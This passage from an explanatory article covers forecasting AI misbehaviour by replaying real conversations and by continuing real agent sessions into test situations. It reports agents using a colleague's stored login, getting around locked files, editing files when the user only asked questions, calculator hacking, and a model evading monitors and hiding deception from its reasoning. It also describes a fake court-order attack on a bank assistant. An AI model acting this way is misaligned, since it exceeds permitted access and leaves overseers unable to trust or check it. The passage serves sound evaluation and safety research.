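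They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge saw the real and simulated endings of a session and had to pick the real one. The simulation fooled the judge 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, where 50% would be a perfect imitation. They developed the simulator against this kind of judge over eight rounds, so a different judge might do better.

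OpenAI used the same approach before releasing its next major model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this mainly as evidence about use by its own staff, because outside customers set different tasks.

### A version for outsiders

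People outside OpenAI can replay WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, but not OpenAI's private conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with three models. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. The forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would do better, compared with 50% for guessing.

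Some forecasts missed by much more than the average. In a related analysis of five models, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. Six categories related to agents, such as lying about tools, had raw errors about 37 times as large as the others, because WildChat users were mostly chatting. Outsiders also cannot usually see a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error for the deception categories only from 3.6 to 4.0, though forecasts of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse.

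Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare different companies' models. They had 15 models answer 10,000 of its prompts and used GPT-5.4 to flag responses it judged misaligned. Eleven of these models had published scores from Petri, whose scenarios are synthetic and often extreme. The two methods ranked the models the same way in 53 of 55 pairs.

This suggests that adversarial tests can rank models correctly for ordinary use even when they greatly overestimate how often the models fail. But Sheahan and Carroll point out that common faults, such as making things up, may also drive Petri's overall scores. And if newer models are better at almost everything, nearly any two tests will rank them alike. So the agreement is weak evidence about any particular failure, such as disclosing the wrong account.

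### Adding a test to a real session

Testers can also start from a real session and steer it towards a situation they want to examine. LURE (Ivanov and Africa, 2026) replays a session between a user and an agent and adds a single test request at the end. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* calls the results nearly as realistic as genuine conversations.

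In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 sessions from SWE-Chat, a public collection of real work with coding agents. A language model chose a natural place to cut each session. Because some failures take more than one message to appear, an auditor then continued the session for up to three exchanges, playing both the user and the computer. The judge read the whole session but scored only what happened after the cut.

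The continuations kept most of the realism of the originals. When a judge compared them with other real sessions, their realism win rate was 0.42, against 0.43 for the sessions they continued. Audits that the same auditor wrote from scratch scored 0.29. These figures come from ten sessions and one inexpensive judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and a stronger model might detect more. In the full set of 900 audits, no target stated that it was being tested, and five raised the possibility.

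Lim and Neo tested three situations on three models, with 100 audits for each combination:

| Situation | Failure | Failure rates | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's login is rejected, and a colleague's is stored nearby | The agent uses the colleague's login | 1% to 6% | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| The file that the agent needs to edit is locked | The agent gets around the lock | 87% to 94% | GPT-5.6 Terra |
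| The user only asks questions | The agent changes files anyway | 6% to 31% | Kimi K3 |

The alarming figures for the locked file may reflect agents reasonably taking the lock for a mistake. Lim and Neo therefore reran these audits with a written rule against unlocking or editing read-only files. DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 Terra stopped bypassing the lock, while Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 of 100 audits. This is a good use of refinement because changing one detail distinguished between two explanations for the same result.

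The other two rows are harder to interpret. In some audits with the colleague's login, the agent never ran a command that would have revealed it, so the rate among agents that saw the login is higher. For the questions, a person checked ten audits and disagreed with the judge on three, in all of which the agent had edited only comments or documents. The judge's instructions counted such edits as failures, but many users would not mind them.

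These percentages are not deployment rates. The sessions were real, but Lim and Neo added the locked file to each one, and nobody knows how often agents encounter a locked file in ordinary work. They also discarded sessions with known misbehaviour and limited how many came from any one project. In the notation used for the bank, a continuation audit gives a better estimate of V(S), the failure rate in a situation, but does not estimate μ(S), how often that situation arises.

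### How replay and refinement help each other

Replay can supply the missing μ(S). Suppose the bank replays 20,000 of its conversations, each one message long for simplicity. At the rates from the court-order example, about 20 customers cite a court order, and the new model discloses the wrong account to 8 of them and to 2 of the other customers. The estimated failure rate is 10 in 20,000, or 0.05%, and chance would typically change the count by about three.

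Twenty conversations are too few to show which court orders work, so the auditor uses them as starting points for several hundred variations. It finds that the assistant complies 90% of the time when the order comes from a foreign court. The bank then searches a full month of 300,000 conversations and finds three such orders. Multiplying those three orders by the 90% rate, as when reweighting a refined set, gives about three disclosures a month out of some 150. The weakness is serious but accounts for very few of the bank's current failures. The 90% rate is less certain than the count of three orders, because it comes from the auditor's variations and three real cases are too few to check it.

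Replay can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test. Williams and colleagues report that their audit of replayed conversations would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, which introduced it. The original conversations contained no examples because the older model did not behave this way. This is their only such success, and the behaviour was fairly common, so it is little evidence of how well the audit would find rarer failures. After GPT-5.4's release, they searched about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of failure. Assuming the audit recognises any new kind that appears at least ten times, they conclude that none occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies.

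A finding from replay can then become a seed for an auditor. When OpenAI replayed coding sessions with GPT-5.5, it sorted the flagged ones by what the user wanted and what the model did wrong. In one group that had become more common, the user only asked questions and the model took action anyway. Lim and Neo audited other models for the same behaviour and found that it varies widely between them. They report that Anthropic likewise started some of its audits of Mythos 5 from selected internal sessions with Claude Code.

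When the bank works this way, it should set some conversations aside so that it does not measure a category's failure rate on the conversations that suggested the category.

### What old conversations cannot show

Replay misses failures that are too rare to appear in the sample. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. ChatGPT handles so many messages that an even rarer failure could still affect many people.

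Old conversations also contain only what people could do at the time, so they cannot cover a new feature such as document uploads. A more capable model may attract new uses even without new features. For example, customers who used to ask for their balance may start asking the assistant to manage their savings. The GPT-5 models in Williams and colleagues' study were similar products released a few months apart, and the researchers warn against assuming that the forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do. Until a trial release provides real conversations, the bank would have to test new features with invented scenarios.

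The judge may miss some failures that are in the sample. It often has to read the model's private reasoning to recognise deception. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning, and that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when instructed to. If a model hid its deception in this way, both the rate of deception forecast before release and the rate measured afterwards would be low.

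Attackers who adapt are the hardest case for replay, because the logs contain only what people tried on the old assistant. If the new assistant resists the story about the court order but would believe someone claiming to be a police officer, replay shows an improvement, even though a real thief would soon make that claim. OpenAI therefore tests Astra separately against automated attackers that change their approach over several turns. The attackers get n attempts, and the model passes only if all of them fail.
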